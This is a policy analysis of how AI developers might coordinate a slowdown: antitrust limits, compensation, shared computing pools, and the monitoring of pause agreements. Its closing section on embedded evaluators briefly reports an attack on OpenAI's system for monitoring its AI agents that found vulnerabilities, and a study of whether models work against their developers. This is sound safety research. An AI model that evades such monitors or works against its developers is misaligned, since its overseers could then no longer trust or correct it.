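### Agreements to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

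The form of an agreement affects which test applies. Holland & Knight contrast developers that promise to slow down together with developers that jointly invest in safety research while each sets its own timetable. Felstead compares four versions of the coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed:

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
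| Developers sign a contract to pause together | High, because a court may see a limit on output |
| Developers hire the same auditor and pause if any model fails its tests | Uncertain, though objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
| The law requires a pause | None |

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not count safety as a benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous construction. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. A developer could reply that its customers want safe models, so joint testing improves the product. That argument is weaker for a pause, which withholds the product from customers who want it now.

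### Paying a rival for restraint

Compensation adds a legal problem, because A and B would be paying a competitor to hold back. The Supreme Court considered such payments in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay, the maker of the testosterone drug AndroGel, had sued companies that planned to sell cheaper copies, claiming they infringed its patent. Under the settlement, those companies would keep their copies off the market until 2015, more than five years before the patent expired, and Solvay would pay them, including an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year to Actavis.

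The Court told lower courts to judge such settlements under the rule of reason, rather than approving them or presuming them illegal. It warned that a large, unexplained payment may be a way to share the profits from avoided competition. A company could explain a payment as saved litigation costs or a fair price for services.

Developers can use this to distinguish acceptable compensation from suspicious compensation. C needs a payment of 7, less than the 11 that adoption costs it. If the 11 is auditors' fees and engineers' salaries, A and B can show that they are sharing documented costs. If it is sales that C loses by delaying a model, the payment looks much more like Solvay's. Antitrust law may therefore allow compensation for testing but forbid it for delay, even though delay could cost a developer far more.

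The analogy may be too favourable to developers, however. The Court applied the rule of reason partly because a valid patent would have entitled Solvay to keep competitors out. An AI developer has no comparable right to stop a rival from training a better model. If it simply paid the rival to wait, a court might find the deal illegal per se. But unlike Solvay, which kept selling while its competitors waited, A and B would follow the same safety rule as C. That supports their claim to be acting for safety, but it would also leave customers with fewer alternatives.

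### The debate over a waiver

In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let developers discuss a pause, but not necessarily agree to one.

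Supporters of legal protection argue that uncertainty about antitrust law deters even cooperation that a court would allow. Felstead proposes amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit the damages they pay to actual losses instead of three times that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead would let developers restrict output in response to a demonstrated danger, for a limited time and subject to review. A 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats could serve as another model.

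Antitrust officials are wary of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He meant that incumbents could use the combination to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse.

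The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected answers from independent antitrust specialists of differing political views, who were nearly as sceptical. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Another worried that once regulators accepted safety as an excuse for less competition, they would have to consider many other social goals too.

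Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states how it would apply the law to the plan. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, said that any leading developer with a concern would get a meeting. The FTC and the department could also replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so his opposition to an exemption doesn't mean that he opposes guidance.

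Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing and warnings about dangerous models. In 2014 the two agencies issued a similar statement on cyber threats, which Mondaq calls a useful model for sharing technical information. But it doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Guidance also binds only the agencies that issue it. Courts may find it persuasive, but states and private plaintiffs can still sue.

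### Lawsuits for and against a slowdown

Four AI subscribers sued on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the four pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. They also cite the July statement by AI companies' employees as evidence that the coordination began earlier. They argue that a slower pace makes their subscriptions less valuable.

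According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous." They don't object to each company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation.

The companies' best defense may be that they never made an agreement. Public support for an essay is not a contract, and Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination as a violation. Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption also suggests that it could decide alone. But an illegal agreement need not be written down, and four rivals endorsing a joint slowdown on the same day is more suspicious than if they had just happened to slow down. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the case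 was still at an early stage in November, when a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other companies.

Steps that make a pacing agreement more dependable would also make such a case easier to prove. A signed schedule with audits and compensation would give rivals more reason to trust one another and plaintiffs more evidence than a vague endorsement, which provides little of either.

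Other plaintiffs want courts to stop further development of the most advanced models. In November 2026 a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX's AI division under California law, seeking such an order, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The order would bind all five companies without an agreement among them, so it would avoid the antitrust problem.

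An order against one developer would be less even-handed. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson responded by calling for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

### Buying from the member that loses

Cartels have long had to find ways to compensate members without paying them openly. In the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, each producer had a sales quota. A company that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the following year from a company that had sold less.

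Suppose the cartel price is 10 per tonne and every member can produce a tonne for 4. Firm A sells 100 tonnes too many and firm C sells 100 too few. A then buys 100 tonnes from C at the cartel price. A pays 10 for each tonne it could have made for 4, so it loses 600, and C gains 600. The purchase transfers A's profit from overselling to C without any loss of value.

This works so well because the firms make similar citric acid at the same cost. If C spent 6 to make each tonne, A would still lose 600 but C would gain only 400. C would then receive two-thirds of the value A gave up, less than the 7/8 that the three developers need.

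Developers could also pay one another by buying services. During a pause, A could serve its customers with idle chips rented from C, if C had any, or C could run safety tests for A and B. If A and B paid far above the market price, a court could treat the excess as payment for restraint, just as it could with cash. If they paid the market price and C kept 20% of it as profit, they would have to buy services worth 35 for C to earn 7. This would cost them little extra if they needed the services anyway, but they might not need that many.

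A and B could instead do some of C's safety work. If they already had the tools and staff, they might spend only 5 on tests that would cost C 7. C would save enough to stay, and A and B would keep 3 of the 8 they gain from its membership. But C would have to give its rivals access to unreleased models, and it might refuse if it thought they would learn more than they needed to.

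## Sharing computing power

Besides using chips to compensate a member for following a safety rule, developers can pool them, and each can draw what it needs for safety tests or other work. Members can shut a developer that doesn't contribute out of the pool, but they can't keep it from benefiting from a safety rule. A developer that leaves the pool gets back only its own chips.

Members of a compute pool compete for the same resource. Two developers can both benefit from preventing an accident, but only one of them can use a given hour on a chip. They also can't save unused hours, because a chip that sits idle tonight can't do twice the work tomorrow.

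Pooling computing power is attractive because needs rise and fall. In *Karma*, Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023) examined usage records from Google and the database company Snowflake. For 40% to 70% of users, the standard deviation of demand for processors and memory was at least half their average demand. An AI developer with a long queue of research jobs may have steadier needs than these users and fewer idle chips to lend.

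### When busy periods alternate

Suppose developers A and B own 100 chips each, and a developer gains one unit of value from each chip it uses for a quarter. A busy developer needs 150 chips and a quiet one needs 50. The table shows what each developer gains over two quarters, alone and in a pool that passes idle chips to whoever needs them.

| Pattern of needs | A alone | A in pool | B alone | B in pool |
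|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B take turns being busy | 150 | 200 | 150 | 200 |
| Both busy, then both quiet | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| A always busy, B always quiet | 200 | 300 | 100 | 100 |

If their busy quarters alternate, each gains 50. If their busy quarters coincide, neither has chips to spare when the other needs them. If B is always quiet, A gets the whole benefit. If running the pool also costs each developer 5 for software and security, both lose by pooling when their busy quarters coincide, and B loses when it is always quiet.

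Rival developers may well need extra computing power at the same time. They often release models in response to one another, and a newly discovered danger could leave all of them needing chips to run the same tests. A pool would work better if its members were at different stages of development.

*Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) defines two properties that a pool should have. A pool offers a sharing incentive if every member that reports its needs honestly gets at least as much useful computing as it would from its own contribution alone, which is the participation condition applied to a pool. A pool is strategy-proof if no member can gain by misreporting its needs.

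Suppose A and B are both busy and the pool divides its 200 chips in proportion to their requests. If each asks for 150, each gets 100. If A asks for 450 and B still asks for 150, A gets 150 and B gets 50, so this rule rewards exaggeration. Under max–min fairness, each member is entitled to an equal share, and the others can use only the part it doesn't request. A then gets 100 whether it asks for 150 or 450.

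Neither property accounts for what a rival does with borrowed chips. Suppose a developer's payoff falls by 0.6 for each chip it lends for a quarter, because it loses competitive position. When A and B take turns, the quiet developer loses 30 this quarter and gains 50 the next. If a refusal to lend would end the pool, the quiet developer lends only if −30 + 50δ ≥ 0, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.6. A developer whose own new data centre opens next quarter won't need to borrow chips then, so it has no reason to lend now. If the lender lost 1 or more per chip, the pool could not last at any discount factor below 1.

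### Dividing several resources

Computing jobs need processors, memory and network connections in different proportions. In *Dominant Resource Fairness*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) extended max–min fairness to such cases. A member's dominant resource is the one its jobs need most, measured as a fraction of the pool's supply. Their rule gives every member the same fraction of its own dominant resource and makes that fraction as large as possible.

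In their standard example, a pool has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of B's needs 3 processors and 1 GB.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the processors per task | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Fraction of the memory per task | 2/9 | 1/18 |
| Dominant resource | Memory | Processors |
| Allocation | 3 processors, 12 GB | 6 processors, 2 GB |
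| Tasks completed | 3 | 2 |
| Tasks completed with half of everything | 2.25 | 1.5 |

If A completes *y* tasks and B completes *z*, equal dominant shares require 2*y*/9 = *z*/3. The processors run out first, when *y* + 3*z* = 9, so *y* is 3 and *z* is 2. A gets two-thirds of the memory, and B gets two-thirds of the processors. Each completes more tasks than it would with half of the pool.

Lying doesn't help B. If it claims that each task needs 6 GB, the rule reserves memory that B can't use, and B completes only 1.5 tasks. In their slides *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues compare this rule with a market in which A and B start with equal budgets. The market leaves nothing idle, but B can gain by lying. It completes 1.64 tasks if it is honest and 1.8 if it claims to need 2 GB per task.

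Users of real systems have exploited such weaknesses. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy, for example 80% of the time. Some users ran programs just to keep the machines busy. A developers' pool that rewarded high use could have the same problem, and an outsider might struggle to tell a pointless training run from a failed experiment.

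### Unequal contributions and changing needs

Equal dominant shares suit members that contribute equally. If A had supplied 8 of the 9 processors and 16 of the 18 GB, it could complete 4 tasks alone but only 3 in the pool, so it would leave.

Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, solved this problem by weighting members by their contributions. They proved that the rule keeps the sharing incentive and that even a group of members can't gain by lying together. With a weight of 8 for A and 1 for B, A completes 4.41 tasks and B completes 0.37, compared with 4 and 0.33 if each works alone.

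Adding resources to the pool can make a member worse off. Suppose shares are equal again and the pool's memory doubles to 36 GB. Each of A's tasks now uses only 1/9 of the memory, so A has to complete more tasks to reach the same dominant share as B. A completes 4.5 tasks, while B falls from 2 to 1.5 and loses everything it gained from pooling. According to Ghodsi and colleagues, no allocation rule can prevent such losses if it also guarantees each member its share and leaves no useful resource idle. An existing member may therefore oppose a newcomer whose hardware would leave that member worse off.

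The rule also assumes that members can divide their work into pieces of any size. If two developers each need 60 chips at once to train a model, and each gets 50, neither can train. Parkes and colleagues found that when tasks are indivisible, no rule can be strategy-proof, offer the sharing incentive and always use the resources efficiently at the same time.

The two developers could take turns, but dominant resource fairness doesn't account for who went first. Sadok, Campista and Costa point out that it is fair only while needs stay the same, and propose a version that also counts past use. Counting past use gives members a new reason to lie. Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos (2021), in *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands*, showed that members can gain by misreporting under a similar version, by at most a factor of 1 + ρ, where ρ measures how much the importance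 of a resource differs between members.

Zahedi and Freeman give an example with a single resource. Three members contribute 1 unit each in every period. A and B always need 2 units, while C needs nothing for two periods and then needs 6. If the pool applies max–min fairness separately in each period, A and B get 1.5 units each in the first two periods, and all three get 1 unit in the third. A and B end up with 4 units each and C with 1. C would also have had 1 useful unit alone, so the pool technically meets the sharing incentive, but C has lent 2 units and received nothing for them.

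### Credits for lending

A credit scheme records which members have lent computing power and gives them priority later. In Karma, a scheme that Vuppalapati and colleagues designed, each member is guaranteed a fixed part of its share in every period. The rest goes into the pool, and the member receives free credits for it. A member also earns one credit for each guaranteed unit that it doesn't use and another member borrows. Borrowing a unit uses one credit. When there isn't enough for everyone, the members with the most credits borrow first. When there is more than enough, the scheme first lends out units from the donors with the fewest credits, so that they can catch up.

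In the researchers' example, three users share 6 units. Each user's share is 2 units, of which 1 is guaranteed. Each user starts with 6 credits and receives 1 free credit every period. The table shows what they get.

| Period | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 8 |

C asks for little in the first three periods and ends them with 11 credits, compared with 6 for A and 7 for B. In the fourth period, all three want more than the pool can supply. Each gets its guaranteed unit, and C gets the other three because it has the most credits. In the fifth, C still has the most credits and borrows two of the three spare units, while B borrows the other. Max–min fairness in each period would have given A a total of 10 units, B 9 and C 5.

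Vuppalapati and colleagues tested Karma on a shared memory cache, which stores frequently used data for quick access. They replayed 15 minutes of demand from 100 Snowflake customers and reallocated the memory every second. With fixed equal shares, the fastest user completed 7.8 times as many operations per second as the slowest. The ratio was 4.3 under max–min fairness and 1.8 under Karma. Both Karma and max–min fairness used about 95% of the memory. Users who had hoarded memory met 17% to 60% more of their needs once they started giving up what they weren't using.

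These are good results, but memory is much easier to reassign than chips in the middle of a training run. Developers sharing a pool might have to lend chips for weeks at a time, leaving fewer chances to repay a loan before circumstances changed.

Karma also doesn't guarantee the sharing incentive. Zahedi and Freeman simulated 50 members over 500 periods, using Google's records of demand for processors. With half of each share guaranteed, 36.5% of members did worse under Karma than they would have done with their own resources, though even the worst-off member got about 96% of the useful computing it would have had alone. A loss of that size might not matter much to departments of one company, but it could lead a developer to leave the pool.

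Zahedi and Freeman therefore designed a stricter scheme called LendRecoup. Each member has first claim on its own contribution, plus any credits or minus any debts. In their three-member example, C claims all 3 units in the last period and everyone ends up with 3. A and B would have had 3 each alone, so C now takes the whole gain from pooling. In the simulation, no member lost by sharing, and the pool did as much useful work as under Karma.

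LendRecoup isn't strategy-proof, however. Zahedi and Freeman proved that no scheme can be strategy-proof if it treats all members alike, uses resources efficiently and repays lenders in this way. In their proof, a member hides its need for 1 unit in the first period, earns priority for later and raises its total from 4 to 4.5 units.

Under Karma, members are also tempted to understate their needs. Vuppalapati and colleagues showed that overstating needs never helps, at least when no part of a member's share is guaranteed. Understating them can raise a member's total allocation by up to 50%, but only if the member knows what everyone will need in future. With three members, one that guesses wrong could get as little as 40% of what it would have got by being honest. That risk should discourage most users of a large cloud, but it may be less of a deterrent among three or four AI developers that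 already know a lot about one another.

A count of units lent doesn't show how urgently a member needed them. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes a scheme in which users earn points by giving way and bid them when they are in a hurry. A developer could give up routine experiments and save its points for a safety test it had to finish before a launch.

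Credits also lose their value if the pool breaks up. Karma gives members so many initial credits that they never run out, and a member that leaves after borrowing heavily owes nothing. New members start with the average number of credits, so a heavy borrower could leave and rejoin to restore its priority. A small group would notice this, but it would still need a deposit or a contract to recover what the member borrowed.

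### Training a model together

Developers can also pool data and computing power to train one model. In federated learning, each participant trains a shared model on its own data and sends the others only the resulting changes to the model. This keeps the data private but makes it harder to see who has contributed. A participant can free-ride by sending changes based on little or poor data and still receive the finished model.

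Bassily, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels*, study a simpler version. Each of *k* members holds one piece of data and wants to estimate an average for the whole population. Members add random noise to their data before sharing them. The number ε is higher when a member adds less noise, which makes the joint estimate more accurate but exposes more of that member's data. Member *i* bears a total burden of

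σ²/*k* + (2/*k*²) Σ 1/ε*ⱼ*² + *cf*(*k*)ε*ᵢ*,

where the sum runs over all the members. The first two terms are the error of the joint estimate. The last is the member's privacy cost, where *c* is its concern for privacy and *f*(*k*) reflects how the risk changes with the size of the group. A developer outside the group has no privacy cost but bears the full error σ² of an estimate from its own data.

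Suppose there are three members, σ² is 2.7, and *c* and *f*(*k*) are both 1. The table shows each member's burden if all three use the same ε.

| ε | Error | Privacy cost | Total burden | Burden alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.09 | 0.75 | 2.84 | 2.70 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 2.57 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 2.00 | 3.07 | 2.70 |

The group can last at the middle level of accuracy but not at the other two. At the lowest level, the joint estimate isn't good enough to justify sharing, and at the highest, members lose too much privacy.

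Even at the middle level, each member wants to add more noise than it promised. If one secretly lowers its ε to 0.76, its burden falls from 2.57 to 2.49, but the other two members' burden rises to 2.73, so they would be better off leaving. If all three could choose freely, each would pick 0.76, all would have a burden of 2.81, and no group would form.

Bassily and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for large groups. Letting members choose how much noise to add is highly inefficient, but if a central organiser sets one level and members decide only whether to join, the results come within a constant factor of the best possible. Members could use cryptographic proofs to show that they had added the required amount of noise without revealing their data.

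The model covers estimating an average, which is far simpler than training an advanced AI model. It does allow for each extra member adding to the risk of a leak. If the privacy cost rose in proportion to the number of members, it would triple in the middle row and the group would break up. That assumption seems to fit a pool of direct competitors better than a pool of hospitals in different countries.

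Organisations that compete less have built large data pools. Bassily and colleagues cite ENGAGE, in which 24 research organisations combined genetic data on more than 600,000 people, more than any of them could have studied alone, and found better markers for diseases such as type 2 diabetes. Felstead suggests that AI developers jointly build models for safety evaluation. This might be the easiest place for them to begin, because they would give away less of what they sell.

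### Public pools and donated time

The funders of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, divide its computing time much as they should according to the theory. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers, paid about half of LUMI's budget of more than €200 million, and a group of countries led by Finland paid the rest. EuroHPC allocates half of the computing time, and the countries divide the other half according to what each paid. Each country therefore has a claim to time on a larger machine than it could have bought with its contribution alone.

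The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot in the United States relies more on donations. The National Science Foundation launched it in January 2024 with other federal agencies, companies and nonprofits. Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits, and Nvidia offered $30 million in computing and software. Academic researchers and teachers benefit, and the companies get goodwill and future customers who know their products. A federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the full programme, far more than the two companies offered.

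Donors also supply computing time for outside safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million in funding, and Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in credits. The researchers have no chips to lend, so a system that rewards past lending would not help them. Their access depends on the donors' continued interest and is most at risk when chips are scarce.

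### Buying time from a rival

AI developers already use one another's computing power on a much larger scale, but they pay for it. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, although its Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. The next month it committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, which agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. That purchase is worth 1,500 times as much as Microsoft's donation to the NAIRR pilot. OpenAI also began using Google's cloud in 2025.

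Payment gives a member that always lends computing power a reason to keep lending. Google doesn't need Anthropic to lend it chips in return, because it earns revenue immediately. Its stake in Anthropic also gains value if Anthropic does well. These deals show that fierce competitors will share computing power if they are paid enough. They are weaker evidence that developers would pool computing power for safety work, which brings in less revenue to pay for the chips.

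### A joint laboratory

Some proposals would combine chips, staff and data in one international laboratory. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member countries would share the benefits and prohibit such work elsewhere. Others have suggested a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated that its version would cost roughly €30 to €35 billion over the first three years.

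CERN's members pay according to their national income, and a small member country can use a collider it could never afford to build. The largest AI companies, however, already have enough chips to train advanced models alone. They would contribute the most to a joint laboratory and gain the least from its computing power, like the developer that supplied 8 of the 9 processors. Giving them computing time in proportion to their contributions might keep them in, but it would also preserve their advantage over the other members. The consortium would instead prohibit them from continuing alone. That would work only if every country capable of hosting a rival project joined and enforced the ban.

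## Monitoring and who pays for it

A ban on rival projects achieves little if a country can run one unnoticed, and a promise among developers achieves little if one of them can break it unnoticed. Monitoring works only if a breach leaves evidence, the other members find that evidence before the violator benefits, and they are willing to pay for the search.

What an agreement limits largely determines how easily others can detect a breach. If developers promise not to release a model before June, everyone will see a release in May, but a developer that has promised not to train one can do so unseen in its own data centres. A limit on the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research, as Dean and Larsen propose, is even harder to check, because the same chips may serve customers one hour and run experiments the next.

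### Finding a breach late

In the three-developer example, A and B learned of a breach by C at the end of the period in which it happened. They might easily take longer to find out. C's breach lowers their payoffs from 6 to 2, but they won't notice the loss if it is in protection against a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

Suppose C breaches and goes undetected for *k* periods. It gets 8 in each of them and 0 afterwards, which is worth 8(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Complying gives C 1 per period, worth 1/(1 − δ), so C complies only if δᵏ ≥ 7/8. A and B get 6 per period by complying, so they need only δᵏ ≥ 1/4.

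| Periods before the others find out | Discount factor A and B need | Discount factor C needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.935 |
| 4 | 0.707 | 0.967 |
| 8 | 0.841 | 0.983 |

With a delay of four periods, C will breach if it sees even a 4% chance per period that the agreement will end for some other reason. With a delay of one period, that chance would have to exceed 12.5%.

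Slow detection also weakens compensation. When A and B found a breach at once, an equal division of the gains lowered C's required discount factor to 0.46. If they take four periods to find it and pay C after each period in which they notice no breach, C collects three payments while cheating, and its required discount factor rises to about 0.88.

Inspectors usually find breaches at unpredictable times. If they have a chance *q* of noticing C's breach in each period, C complies only if δ ≥ 7/(7 + *q*). When *q* is one in four, δ must be at least 0.966, almost the same threshold as when inspectors are certain to find the breach after four periods.

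Faster discovery costs money, and the expense can undo the benefit. Suppose monitoring that exposes any breach within one period costs each member *f* per period. C then gets 1 − *f* by complying and 8 − *f* in the period when it breaches, so it needs a discount factor of at least 7/(8 − *f*). At a fee of 0.5, monitoring lowers the requirement from 0.967 to 0.933. But if the fee is above about 0.76, C is harder to keep in the agreement than with slow, free discovery, because the fee leaves it little to lose if the agreement ends. A and B would need a discount factor of only 0.28 at the same fee.

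### Gan's agreement game

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, a leader and a follower, that are considering a pause in advanced AI development. Each values survival at 1 and full control over AI at 4, and expects half of that control unless one country secretly advances without being caught. Survival with half the control is therefore worth 1 + 4/2 = 3. If both pause, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and waiting reduces each country's payoff by 0.2, so each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

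| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 each |
| One advances secretly and the other keeps waiting | 3.2 for the one that advances, 0.6 for the other |
| Both race | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The leader therefore proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, which the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, each pays 27*m* in advance and then decides whether to pause or advance secretly. Evidence of a secret advance turns up at random, on average *m* times a month. If it turns up within the response window of *w* months, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because continuing to wait would yield only 0.6.

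A country that cheats escapes discovery for the whole window with probability e^(−*mw*). Its expected payoff is 3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*)), before the cost of monitoring, which it has paid in any case. This is no better than the 2.5 from pausing if

*mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

With a window of 12 months, *m* has to be at least 0.032 findings a month to deter cheating. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. The agreement is possible because the minimum is below this limit. At 0.032 findings a month, monitoring takes up 0.86 of each country's gain and leaves 0.64.

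Monitoring at that level would catch only 32% of secret advances in time. It still deters cheating because a country that gets caught loses more than it would have gained. The most monitoring the two countries would pay for would catch 49%. Catching 90% would require 0.19 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain. A government that valued control over AI more highly than Gan assumes might well cheat anyway.

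Gan varies the cost of monitoring for both countries together. The same formulas also cover a case that Gan doesn't consider, in which the unit cost doubles to 54 for only one country, perhaps because its data centres are more scattered. That country would pay for at most 0.028 findings a month. The agreement needs 0.032, so the country would refuse, even though the two together would gain 3.0 and spend only about 2.6 on monitoring. The other country could cover the shortfall with a side payment of about 0.22, and could afford up to 0.64. If it paid in advance, neither country's temptation to cheat would change.

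### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A country that cheats in the second year of the pause therefore advances faster than one that cheats on the first day.

The follower catches up partly by copying the leader and partly through its own research. Suppose copying closes a share *s* of the gap *G* each month and its own research covers a further *r*. It will then catch up with a leader that has stopped in (1/*s*) ln(1 + *sG*/*r*) months. If *s* is 0.1 and copying initially contributes four times as much as research, this takes 16 months. Once research is twice as fast, it takes 11, although the gap hasn't changed. Gan's full calculation, in which better models also speed up research, gives these figures:

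| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Each country's gain after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out at month 18.9. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after a finding, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost for both countries means it never starts. In the unequal case, the side payment helps for less than six months. By then, monitoring costs the two countries just over 3.0 in total, and no way of splitting the bill can satisfy both.

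The window is also shorter between close rivals. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, no agreement with it can begin. If two countries are exactly level, a secret advance puts one ahead immediately, and whether an agreement is possible depends on how long a lead that country needs to win. An agreement can last until month 12.4 if it needs 12 months of progress, but there can be no agreement if it needs only six. This is discouraging for the leading US developers, which are rarely more than a few months apart, though a company that falls behind loses customers, while a country that falls behind in Gan's model loses control over the future of AI.

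Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so the dates matter less than the direction in which they move. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, but in its simulation a leader that waits the full 36 months still finishes first after it restarts. In Gan's main scenario, a full-speed race between the two countries carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, but the game assumes only 40%. With the scenario's risks, restarting is at first so dangerous that the threat to restart isn't credible, and an agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Even with adequate monitoring, racing remains an equilibrium if each country expects the other to race.

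### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised employee-like access to outsiders called embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors US regulators station in large banks. Holland & Knight point out that a developer can admit embedded evaluators without coordinating with its competitors, which avoids the antitrust problem.

Anthropic gave six METR researchers this kind of access in October 2026. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company can't block their reports. It can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic gives less trusted evaluators less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need its permission to publish.

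OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying among other things whether training has encouraged models to work against their developers. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

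Small teams can find real problems. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support it.

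But six people can't read everything a large developer produces. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. They also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

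Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make a model's test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. A pacing agreement would need evaluators to check whether a developer is doing more capabilities research than it promised, which is a different and perhaps easier task. None of the current arrangements assigns them that task.

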